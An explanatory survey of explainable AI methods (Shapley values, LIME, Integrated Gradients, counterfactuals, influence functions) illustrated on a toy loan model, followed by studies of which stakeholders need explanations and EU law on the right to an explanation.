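# Explanations of AI Systems: Who Needs Them and How They Mislead

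## What counts as an explanation of an AI system, and how the main methods work

An explanation of an AI system is an account, meant for a person, of why the system gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for producing these accounts. The practice is older than the name. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) notes that the medical program MYCIN already had an explanation component in the 1970s. MYCIN worked from explicit rules, but most current systems use models fitted to data, which can contain far more numbers than anybody could read. The stakeholders who want an explanation include engineers, regulators and affected persons (the people a system helps make decisions about), and they want it for different purposes.

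One small loan model will do for all the methods below. Suppose a lender scores each applicant's risk as

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+2x_1x_2$$

where $x_1$ is debt and $x_2$ is missed payments, both scaled so that 0 means none and 1 means a lot. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 2. An applicant at (1,1), with a lot of both, scores 1 + 2 = 3 and gets a refusal. Debt adds risk by itself in this model. Missed payments add risk only for someone who also has debt, because $x_2$ appears only multiplied by $x_1$.

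### Kinds of explanation

The loan formula is an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow its decision rule directly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees is too complex to explain this way, so people use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. According to *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), it may consist of important features, important training examples or an analysis of where the model's decision flips. Martens and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that this approach adds a second complicated system to explain the first.

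Even the whole formula does not determine how much of the model's output of 3 for this applicant is due to debt, because the term $2x_1x_2$ belongs to both features and any way of splitting it is a convention. The methods below will therefore give different answers even when the model is fully known.

A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the model as a whole. The two can differ a lot. Missed payments matter to the loan score overall, but they make no difference for someone with no debt, since $f(0,x_2)=0$ for every $x_2$. Most of the methods below are local.

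Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. In a credit example from Martens and colleagues, an explanation cites the applicant's "employment stability", which the model does not use. That explanation is unfaithful, but people could easily believe it. A faithful explanation that looks implausible can be more useful. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that told texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Their explanation of one prediction put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation would have been marked down for plausibility, but it revealed that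 the classifier had learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not for the right reason.

### Shapley values

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in one prediction, nearly always by comparison with a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trace this to how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause.

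Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. For a model, the features are the players. Put them in some order, start from the baseline, and switch them one at a time to the applicant's values, crediting each feature with the change in score at the moment it switches. Then do the same for every possible order and average. Written out, feature $i$ among $n$ features receives

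$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest are "absent". The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

The baseline (0,0) is a person with no debt and no missed payments. The calculation uses the scores $f(0,0)=0$, $f(1,0)=1$, $f(0,1)=0$ and $f(1,1)=3$. If debt switches first, it gets 1 and missed payments get the remaining 2. If missed payments switch first, they get 0 and debt gets 3. The averages are 2 for debt and 1 for missed payments, which add up to the gap of 3 between applicant and baseline.

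Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of these properties: the scores add up to the whole gap, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and a feature's score in the sum of two games is the sum of its scores in each. Lundberg and Lee proved a related uniqueness result for a broad class of attribution methods, and the SHAP family of software methods grew out of their paper. But both proofs take $v$ as given, and $v$ depends on how a feature's absence is defined.

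If the baseline is instead a person with the same debt and no missed payments, (1,0), debt gets 0 because it is the same for both people, and missed payments get 3 − 1 = 2. The model and the applicant are unchanged, but the scores 2 and 1 explain why the applicant scores 3 when a person with no debt scores 0, while the scores 0 and 2 explain why the applicant scores 3 when a person equally in debt who paid on time scores 1. With both people as the baseline, averaging gives 1 for debt and 1.5 for missed payments. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through a very similar product model and conclude that each answer is valid relative to its own baseline.

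Another difficulty is that $f(0,1)=0$ is the score of a person with many missed payments and no debt, and a lender may have seen very few such people. The interventional version of Shapley values fills in absent features from the baseline even when this produces an unusual combination. The conditional version averages only over cases that share the applicant's values on the features present. The two versions agree when features are independent of each other but generally differ otherwise. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then suggested assuming independence to make the calculation manageable.

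The other reason for approximation is the amount of computation, since $n$ features have $2^n$ combinations, or about a million for 20 features. Practical versions sample some of the orders, or use the structure of a particular kind of model, as TreeSHAP does to compute exact values for decision trees.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates a complex model near one input with a simple model that a person can read. The user divides the input into parts that can be switched on or off, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. The software generates many variants with random parts switched off and runs the complex model on each. It weights each variant by its closeness to the original, using $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. It then fits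 a linear model with a limited number of non-zero coefficients to the weighted results, and those coefficients are the explanation.

If "off" means 0, the loan model has only four variants, so one can fit the line to all of them. With equal weights, the coefficients are 2 for debt and 1 for missed payments. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficients move towards 3 and 2. At $\sigma=1$, where $D^2$ is the number of features that are off, they are about 2.46 and 1.46. Somebody has to choose $\sigma$, because the model does not determine it.

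The equal-weight line also puts the applicant's own score at 2.5, when the model's output is 3. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's weights are heuristic, so its scores need not add up correctly, and they derived weights that fix this. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, gives infinite weight to the all-on and all-off variants, which forces the line to match the model's output on both. For the loan model, the two scores must therefore total 3, and fitting the line to the other two variants splits that total into 2 and 1, which are the Shapley values.

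Imitations of this kind cannot explain some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. A list of present and absent patches cannot explain that label, because the sepia tone is in every patch.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. For the loan model, the rates are $1+2x_2$ for debt and $2x_1$ for missed payments, so the gradient at (1,1) is (3,2). It needs no baseline, but it doesn't divide the score between the features, since the rates add up to 5 and the score is 3.

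Gradients can miss a feature entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-feature function $1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though setting the feature to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The lender's yes-or-no decision is an extreme case. Unlike the score, it changes only at the threshold, so its gradient is zero for almost every applicant.

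Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The line from (0,0) to (1,1) passes through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. Debt receives the average of $1+2\alpha$ along the line, which is 2, and missed payments receive the average of $2\alpha$, which is 1. The scores again add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. With (1,0) as the baseline, debt receives 0 and missed payments receive 2. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are usually enough.

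Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on the loan model for both baselines, but they don't agree in general. Take the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input and so alone determines the output. Shapley values attribute half to each feature, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective". They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions, each of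 which singles it out within a class of methods.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) discuss using explanations of automated decisions to understand a decision, contest it, or alter future ones.

If the refused applicant's missed payments stay at 1, the score is $3x_1$, which falls to 2 when debt falls by a third. If debt stays at 1, the score is $1+2x_2$, which falls to 2 when missed payments fall by half. The smallest change that gets the applicant accepted depends on how we measure size. If we add the two reductions, the smallest change is to cut debt alone by a third. If we use straight-line distance, it is to cut debt by about 26% and missed payments by about 14%.

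Recourse is a change that the affected person can make to get a better outcome, and only some counterfactuals describe one. A loan applicant can pay down debt, but cannot undo missed payments and can only wait for the lender to stop counting them.

### Training examples, written reasoning and internal features

Another way to explain a prediction is to trace it back to the training data. The direct test of how much one training example matters is to remove it, train again and compare, which is expensive for a large model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an approximation from statistics that avoids the retraining. It measures how the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ would shift if training example $i$ counted for slightly more:

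$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon_i}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x_i,y_i,\hat\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on an example and $H$ is the average second derivative of that error over the training set. The chain rule then converts the shift in parameters into a shift in the prediction being explained.

Suppose the lender fixed the form $x_1+\theta x_1x_2$ and estimated $\theta$ from just four past loans, all to borrowers at (1,1), with recorded risks of 2, 3, 3 and 4. Minimising the squared error gives these borrowers a score of 3, so $\theta=2$. For the loan with outcome 4, the gradient of the error is 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 and $H$ is 2, so the formula gives 1. Removing one of the four loans lowers its weight by 1/4, so the estimated fall in the applicant's score is 0.25. Refitting on the other three loans gives 2.67, a fall of 0.33. The approximation is crude with four examples and improves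 as each one becomes a smaller part of the data. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines a training example's influence as positive if removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

Large language models can also write reasoning in ordinary prose alongside an answer, and readers often take that text as an explanation. The model generates it the same way as any other text, so nothing guarantees that it matches the computation that produced the answer.

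A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers look at which inputs switch each feature on, give it a label such as "French text", and use the labels to interpret what the model represents as it works.

### One applicant, six answers

| Method | Question | Answer for the applicant at (1,1) |
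|---|---|---|
| Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, baseline (0,0) | How does the gap to a person with no debt and no missed payments divide up? | Debt 2, missed payments 1 |
| The same, baseline (1,0) | How does the gap to an equally indebted person who paid on time divide up? | Debt 0, missed payments 2 |
| LIME, $\sigma=1$ | Which linear rule best imitates the model around this applicant? | Debt 2.46, missed payments 1.46 |
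| Gradient | How fast does the score move with a small change in each feature? | Debt 3, missed payments 2 |
| Counterfactual | What change brings the score down to 2? | A third less debt, or half the missed payments |
| Influence of training examples | How far does one past loan push the score up? | Dropping the loan with outcome 4 takes the score from 3 to 2.67 |

No row contradicts another, although a person who asked only "which feature matters more?" would hear debt from some and missed payments from one.

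### Senses of robustness

Writers on explanations use the word robustness for several things. One is explanation stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input, a setting or a random draw changes slightly. Comparing the explanations given to two nearly identical applicants, for example, shows how stable they are to changes in the input. LIME samples its variants at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats that sampling as a source of uncertainty in the result. Martens and colleagues give the example of an approximate SHAP calculation that produces two different sets of important features when run twice with different random seeds.

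It may also be the training run. Suppose debt and missed payments always rose together in the lender's data, so that $x_1=x_2$ for every past customer. The loan model and $x_2+2x_1x_2$ would then fit the data equally well, and a second training run might produce the latter. That model also scores the applicant at 3. Its Shapley values against (0,0) are 1 and 2, while the original's were 2 and 1, and each explanation is faithful to its own model.

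Explanations can be unstable even when the explanation method is not at fault. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model's behaviour may change abruptly from one input to the next, and that a faithful explanation will then change abruptly too.

Resistance to deliberate manipulation is a separate matter, because here somebody wants the explanation to mislead. The easiest manipulation needs no technical skill. A lender who would rather talk about payment history than debt can report the baseline (1,0) and quote the scores 0 and 2, which are correct. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a woman a loan and tells her she needed a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan, but withholds the equally valid counterfactual that she would have got the loan as a man. Sarpong and Commey cite work on technical attacks, in which adversaries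 produced arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the prediction.

Model robustness concerns the prediction, not the explanation. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes it as confidence that minor perturbations will not change the model's prediction or, if they do, that there is a justification. A model can fail to be robust even when its explanations are stable. For example, an applicant at (1, 0.5) scores exactly 2 and gets the loan, but one at (1, 0.51) scores 2.02 and does not. With (0, 0) as the baseline, their Shapley values are practically the same, at (1.5, 0.5) and (1.51, 0.51). Counterfactual explanations are directly related to robustness, because the distance to the nearest counterfactual also measures how much the input can change before the decision flips.

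### Pitfalls of choosing, computing and reading

*Explaining Machine Learning Predictions*, a tutorial at NeurIPS in 2020, covered methods, stakeholders and pitfalls together, as did a 2023 tutorial at the data-mining conference KDD. The pitfalls can be grouped by whether they arise in choosing an explanation, computing it or reading it.

One mistake is to choose a method or baseline that answers a question the recipient did not have. The scores 2 and 1, even if accurate, do little to help the refused applicant who wants to know how to get a loan.

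Computational errors come from using too few samples, using too few steps or running the model on impossible cases. For the applicant, Integrated Gradients with ten steps, and the gradient taken at the end of each step, gives 2.1 and 1.1. These add up to 3.2 instead of the gap of 3, a mismatch that signals the need for more steps, though most methods have no such check.

People can misread an explanation even when its numbers are correct. Someone who sees the scores 0 and 2 may conclude that debt played no part in the refusal, even though cutting the debt by a third would have reversed it. Someone who sees 2 and 1 may expect clearing the debt to lower the score by 2 points, when it would lower it by all 3. Martens and colleagues warn of a subtler confusion between "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". The methods above address only the first question, and a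 model can predict well from features that do not cause default. An explanation may also lead people to over-rely on a model, which means accepting its output when it is wrong.

Bove and colleagues sort failures by where they arise. System-specific failures are misleading explanations, where the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful, and contradictory explanations. Contradictions may occur within a single explanation (competing), between explanations from one method (unstable) or between methods (incompatible). User-specific failures are mismatch, where the explanation has the wrong form for the person; counterintuitive content, which clashes with what an expert already knows; and biased inferences, which come from ordinary habits of thought. In this scheme, mismatch mostly comes from a poor choice of explanation, though it becomes apparent only when someone tries to read it.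 They also argue that failures overlap and can amplify one another, so a practitioner who sees only a confused user may not be able to tell where the problem started.

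## Interviews and surveys on who needs explanations

The refused loan applicant could get six different correct answers about the same score. Which answer is useful depends on who is asking and what they plan to do next. Researchers have tried to sort the people who ask into groups so that designers have some idea of what to explain. They have also interviewed and surveyed some of these people.

### Sorting people by role

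In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) argued that people disagree about what "explainable" means because they come from different communities. Developers want explanations that help them test and debug the applications they build. Theorists want to understand how neural networks work. Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as computer scientists, want assurance that a system is fair and that someone is accountable for it. Users have to decide whether to act on an output, or justify having acted on it.

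This division reflects a real difference in what counts as a good explanation, since developers and theorists care more about how a system works inside, and users and ethicists care more about what it does. Preece and colleagues observe that the first three communities write nearly all the literature on explanation. But their "users" are a very mixed group, which in their example of an insurance company includes the employee who operates the tool, the company's director and the clients who want a policy. An earlier, more careful scheme from the same researchers separated the people who operate a system, the people who make decisions with it and the people those decisions are about. It also had roles for creators, examiners and the people whose data trained the system.

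Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, for 52 minutes on average, and identified three roles. Builders design and test models. Breakers know enough about the subject, the product or the law to notice when a model is wrong, though they may know little about machine learning. Consumers use the model's output in their work. One person can hold several of these roles.

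Unlike the 2018 scheme, this one captures that much explaining happens between colleagues. Practitioners in finance described choosing features with business analysts before any model existed, and a data engineer at a bank said that designing features with the compliance team made it easier to win that team's trust later. However, the scheme has no role for the person affected by a decision. A typical consumer in this scheme is the bank employee who handles a loan request and explains the outcome to the customer, not the customer. This may be a result of whom the researchers interviewed. Seventeen of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine learning engineers, and the researchers found interviewees through industry acquaintances and those acquaintances' referrals.

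### Sorting people by what they know and want

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, objected that defining people by role combines what they know with what they need. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model, but they need different explanations. An auditor may want the same case-by-case detail as an engineer but lack the engineer's training.

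Suresh and colleagues describe knowledge as formal (from textbooks), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience). It can concern machine learning, the subject the data is about, or the wider social setting. A loan applicant may know no machine learning but know well how banks have treated people from her neighbourhood. Suresh and colleagues would consider an explanation of a loan model incomplete if it left out that history.

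Needs come at three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding and trust, which nearly everybody shares. Below them are seven objectives:

- debug or improve the model
- comply with rules
- decide how to act on an output
- justify an action
- find out how one's data is used
- learn about the subject
- contest a decision

The lowest level consists of specific tasks, such as judging whether a single prediction is reliable. A task can serve several objectives. Judging reliability, for example, helps a doctor decide whether to follow a prediction and helps an applicant contest one.

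The scheme by Suresh and colleagues makes it easier to see, for instance, that lawyers and activists may want to contest decisions made about other people. But its nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives make 63 combinations, and it does not indicate which are common or which to serve first. They built the scheme from published work and checked it against 58 papers, so it covers the needs that researchers had already written about.

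*Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 24 people whom AI systems might affect, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Half considered an algorithm that was designed to predict the job prospects of Austrian job-seekers but never went into live use. The other half considered a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm when they fall. Each participant had 30 minutes to question a researcher about the system and then voted on whether to adopt it. They voted eleven to one for the wristband and six to five against the employment algorithm.

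Schmude and colleagues compared their participants' questions with an existing list from AI practitioners. The list included most of the questions about how the algorithm works and what data it learned from, but none about why anybody wanted the system, who was responsible for it, what would happen after it was introduced, or how people could misuse it. Participants who saw high risks asked about intentions, while those who saw low risks asked more about how the system operates. Patients in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* also wanted to know where the data came from and who was behind the system. Feature attributions don't answer questions like these. However, Schmude and colleagues asked people to judge a system in general, before it had decided anything about them, and someone who has just been denied a loan would probably ask something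 more specific.

The table draws mainly on Hong and colleagues, Suresh and colleagues, and Schmude and colleagues.

| Stakeholder | Typical question | Decision that hangs on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Why does the model do badly on these cases? | Whether to change the features, collect more data or retrain |
| Auditor or regulator | Does the model use anything it may not use? | Whether to approve the model |
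| Product manager | Does the model do what the business needs, and where does it fail? | Whether to release it |
| Loan officer | How far can I rely on this score, and what do I tell the customer? | Whether to follow the score or override it |
| Physician | Which of this patient's risk factors could treatment change? | Which treatment to offer |
| Refused applicant | Did the lender make a mistake, and what would change the result? | Whether to contest the refusal, and what to do before applying again |
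| Citizen or job-seeker | Why does the agency want this system, and who is responsible for it? | Whether to support or oppose it |
| Person whose data trained the model | What do they hold about me, and what do they use it for? | Whether to object |

### Who got explanations around 2020

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about fifty people in some thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation methods. They hoped for help with debugging, monitoring models after release, internal audits and answering customers. The other thirty or so described how their organisations already used explanations. The main users were the engineers who had built the models (the first row of the table), and they used explanations to check whether a model had learned something sensible. Domain experts such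 as loan officers and content moderators came second.

Of the eight such uses the paper lists, five were for engineers, three for other staff and none for an affected person. Even the one use of counterfactual explanations, for a model concerned with access to Medicare, was for engineers, although counterfactuals are the kind that most obviously suits someone who wants a different outcome.

The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. Explanations often clashed with what domain experts believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a spurious correlation. Such clashes are useful to engineers but awkward to show customers, so some organisations had an expert check each explanation before a user saw it. Some explanations, such as those that identify the most influential training examples, were too slow to compute on demand. Realistic counterfactuals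 were hard to generate. Explanations also posed a privacy risk, because they can help outsiders reconstruct information about the training data. Many organisations had never decided what they wanted explanations for. One research scientist said that senior managers strongly promoted explainability, but that it sometimes ended up as a checkbox.

These interviews took place before chatbots had hundreds of millions of users, and most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice. The interviews are evidence of how relatively conscientious organisations behaved at the time, but they aren't enough to establish who gets explanations now.

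### A survey of users, builders and policymakers in 2026

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders, and 56 policymakers or policy advisers. They asked about transparency in a broad sense, of which explanations are only one part. Their list had 13 features. Six are things a person might see while using a system:

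- labels that disclose the use of AI
- plain-language explanations
- indicators of confidence
- statements of what the system is and isn't for
- citations of sources
- the standing instructions the company has given the model

The other seven concern how companies run and oversee their systems:

- information about training data
- public documentation
- reports on social and environmental impact
- independent audits
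- benchmarks
- privacy policies
- ways to challenge an answer

Respondents rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5. They also answered yes, no or unsure to whether an AI tool they had used recently or used regularly provided it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage who answered yes, out of those who answered yes or no. They called the difference the gap. On average across the 13 features the results were:

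| Group | Importance (0–100) | Report the feature as available | Gap | Say current practice reflects their needs very well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-users | 81.9 | 46.9% | 35 | 28% |
| Builders | 83.7 | 65.1% | 19 | 53% |
| Policymakers | 83.2 | 60.2% | 23 | 49% |

(The gaps for builders and policymakers are slightly lower in the paper's main text, at 17 and 22.) Indicators of confidence had the largest gap for end-users, at 55 points, and gaps of about 30 points for builders and policymakers.

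The size of a gap means little by itself, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because there is no reason an importance rating of 80 should correspond to 80% of people having the features. Comparing the gaps across groups is more reliable. All three groups rate importance almost the same, so their gaps differ mainly because different shares of people say they have the features. The last column supports the same conclusion without relying on the gaps.

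The reason for the difference is less clear. Respondents reported what they believed their own tool provided, and nobody checked their answers. Eighty per cent of builders said that privacy information was available, against 66% of end-users, which could mean that builders use different tools or that they know where to look. The second explanation has some support, since only 29% of end-users knew of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system's abilities and risks, compared with 73% of builders. Many respondents also did not know whether their tool provided certain information. For independent audits, 121 of the 400 could not say, and the availability figure excludes them.

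Smith and colleagues recruited 290 respondents through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and 110 through their own professional networks, which supplied most of the policymakers. Most of the builders came from Prolific according to the main text, but from the networks according to an appendix. People who know AI researchers are probably more likely than their colleagues to have heard of system cards, so the survey may exaggerate how well policymakers in general, and perhaps builders, are served. About two-thirds of all respondents lived in the United States or South Africa. The survey also had no group for affected persons, such as people whose loans depend on an AI model. They are in a different position from people who chat with one.

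Asked what matters most when they use AI tools, all three groups most often chose accuracy and privacy. Among the less common choices, builders were more likely than end-users to want to understand how a system works, and policymakers were more likely than either group to want to know that AI had produced an output.

Participants' priorities changed with the situation. Everyone first considered a chatbot's answer about the location of the magnetic north pole and picked the three most useful features. Each group then got its own scenario. When end-users asked a chatbot about a headache that had lasted for hours, the share who picked a statement of the system's limits rose from 12% to 44%. When builders had to choose a model for a customer-service chatbot, the share who picked at least one governance feature rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers asked a chatbot about transparency standards and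 did not shift toward governance features, perhaps because they were still only checking a chatbot's answer.

### Finance and farming

Studies of a single sector are smaller but examine people's work more closely. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed twenty finance professionals, mostly in Europe, and asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions for using a system at all, and ease of understanding as the factor that decided whether colleagues would adopt it. Some ranked compliance low because they took it for granted, so a survey that collected only the rankings would have wrongly suggested that compliance mattered little to them.

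One developer showed SHAP plots to a business team that was used to regression coefficients, and the team did not understand them. He then sorted the features by the shape of their effect (linear, inverse or complex) and described them in words. Another interviewee said that the technical detail needed depends on how far back in the process one looks. The person at the final step might only need "no, because your balance is too low", while a developer or auditor tracing the earlier steps needs to see the mechanics. Evite and colleagues interviewed professionals about their own work and did not interview bank customers. They note that such accounts may leave out projects that failed quietly.

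Girmay and Möhrle (2025), in *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*, compared what suppliers think farmers want with what farmers say they want. They showed 13 people from dairy software companies four ways of explaining a warning that a cow might have mastitis, an udder infection, and asked which would suit farmers best. Six chose a list of rules and only one chose a comparison with the rest of the herd. In an earlier survey of 14 farmers, no format was the clear favorite. Many liked the herd comparison or a chart of the cow's readings over time, and several wanted to switch between formats. Some suppliers assumed that farmers want as little information as possible, but one farmer had complained that the short text left out too much. The samples are small, so this is only weak evidence that suppliers misjudge what farmers want, but it is a reason to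 ask users directly.

### Does the role or the task decide what people need?

Sorting stakeholders by role implies that their needs differ by role. Smith and colleagues found that stakeholders shared aims but were not equally provided for, and that their priorities shifted with the scenario. The two views differ partly because they concern different levels. Accuracy and privacy are broad aims, like the long-term goals that Suresh and colleagues also think nearly everybody shares, while the role-based schemes mostly describe day-to-day tasks. The survey was unlikely to detect the engineers' need to debug, which dominated the 2020 interviews, because none of the 13 features it listed was a debugging tool.

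The shifting priorities are a bigger problem for the role-based schemes. Builders chose much as the other groups did when they judged a chatbot's answer, but moved towards governance features when they had to choose a model. This suggests the task matters more than the job title. But each group saw only its own second scenario, so we can't tell from the survey whether end-users would have answered like builders if they had also had to choose a model. People in the same role also differ. In *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, a study of heart care, some patients wanted to know why the clinic used AI, while one was "not really worried about how that outcome was achieved".

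Roles still seem useful for deciding whom to talk to, since a team that forgets affected persons will never hear their questions. But people's tasks look like a better guide to what to show them. The finding that end-users are worse served than builders does not depend on this argument, and it fits what Bhatt and colleagues heard six years earlier.

### What people ask for and what helps them

Interviews and surveys record what people say they want from an explanation. They cannot show whether people would understand the explanation or make better decisions with it. For example, *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) had 698 people read about one of six AI-assisted decisions and rank several styles of explanation. Such a ranking measures how appealing people find each style, and they may find an explanation appealing even when it is unfaithful to how the system works.

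People may not know what explanations they want. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, asked eight practitioners at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck to write down explanation requirements for a driver-assistance system. The practitioners struggled, and they had no shared idea of what an explanation was.

In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) followed a team at a Norwegian hospital for 18 months. The team's model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians could not say. So the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. For the second infant, the model estimated the risk at 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked whether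 she could see what the model had seen.

The developers had expected to need SHAP or something like it, but they built a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could replay the stretches with high scores and judge for themselves. The graph shows no reasons for the scores, but the clinicians used it. They had judged the eighth infant's risk to be low, and when the model put it at 76%, they watched the video again, did a further assessment and decided to monitor the child more closely.

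Through observation, the team found a need that interviews had missed, but they did not show that the graph led to better decisions. The study covered nine infants and three clinicians, the team could show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, and the paper does not report whether the eighth infant turned out to have cerebral palsy. The clinicians came to trust the system, which would be good only if its predictions were reliable.

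Researchers have to measure how people perform with an explanation to find out whether it helps. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) compared explanations in words, maps of important features and decision trees. People liked the explanations in words best and performed better with them than with the maps. But the participants who preferred the maps did not perform best with them, so asking people which kind they liked would have been a poor way to choose one for each person.

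## Legal texts and rulings on who is owed an explanation

Bhatt and colleagues found that, around 2020, most explanations of AI models went to the engineers who had built them. Some laws also require organisations to give explanations to outsiders. In the European Union, the main ones are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier AI systems. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit. None of these laws mentions SHAP or any other method, so someone has to work out which kind of explanation would comply.

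### The GDPR and a refused phone contract

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, they can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decisions' significance and likely consequences for them. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to give the same information without being asked. These duties cover at least the decisions that Article 22 restricts, which software makes alone and which have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In most cases where Article 22 allows such decisions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result.

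In the GDPR, a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble, and legal scholars argued for years over whether it was binding. France and Hungary wrote such a right into their national laws in 2018. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation.

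The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had reached that result, the firm gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Viennese court that later handled the case, this information suggested that her credit was very good, contradicting the assessment behind the refusal.

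Another Austrian court had ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her more information, but the firm provided none and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the order. The Viennese court then appointed an expert to say what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

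The Court of Justice held that a person in CK's position has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges tied this right to Article 22, since people can hardly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

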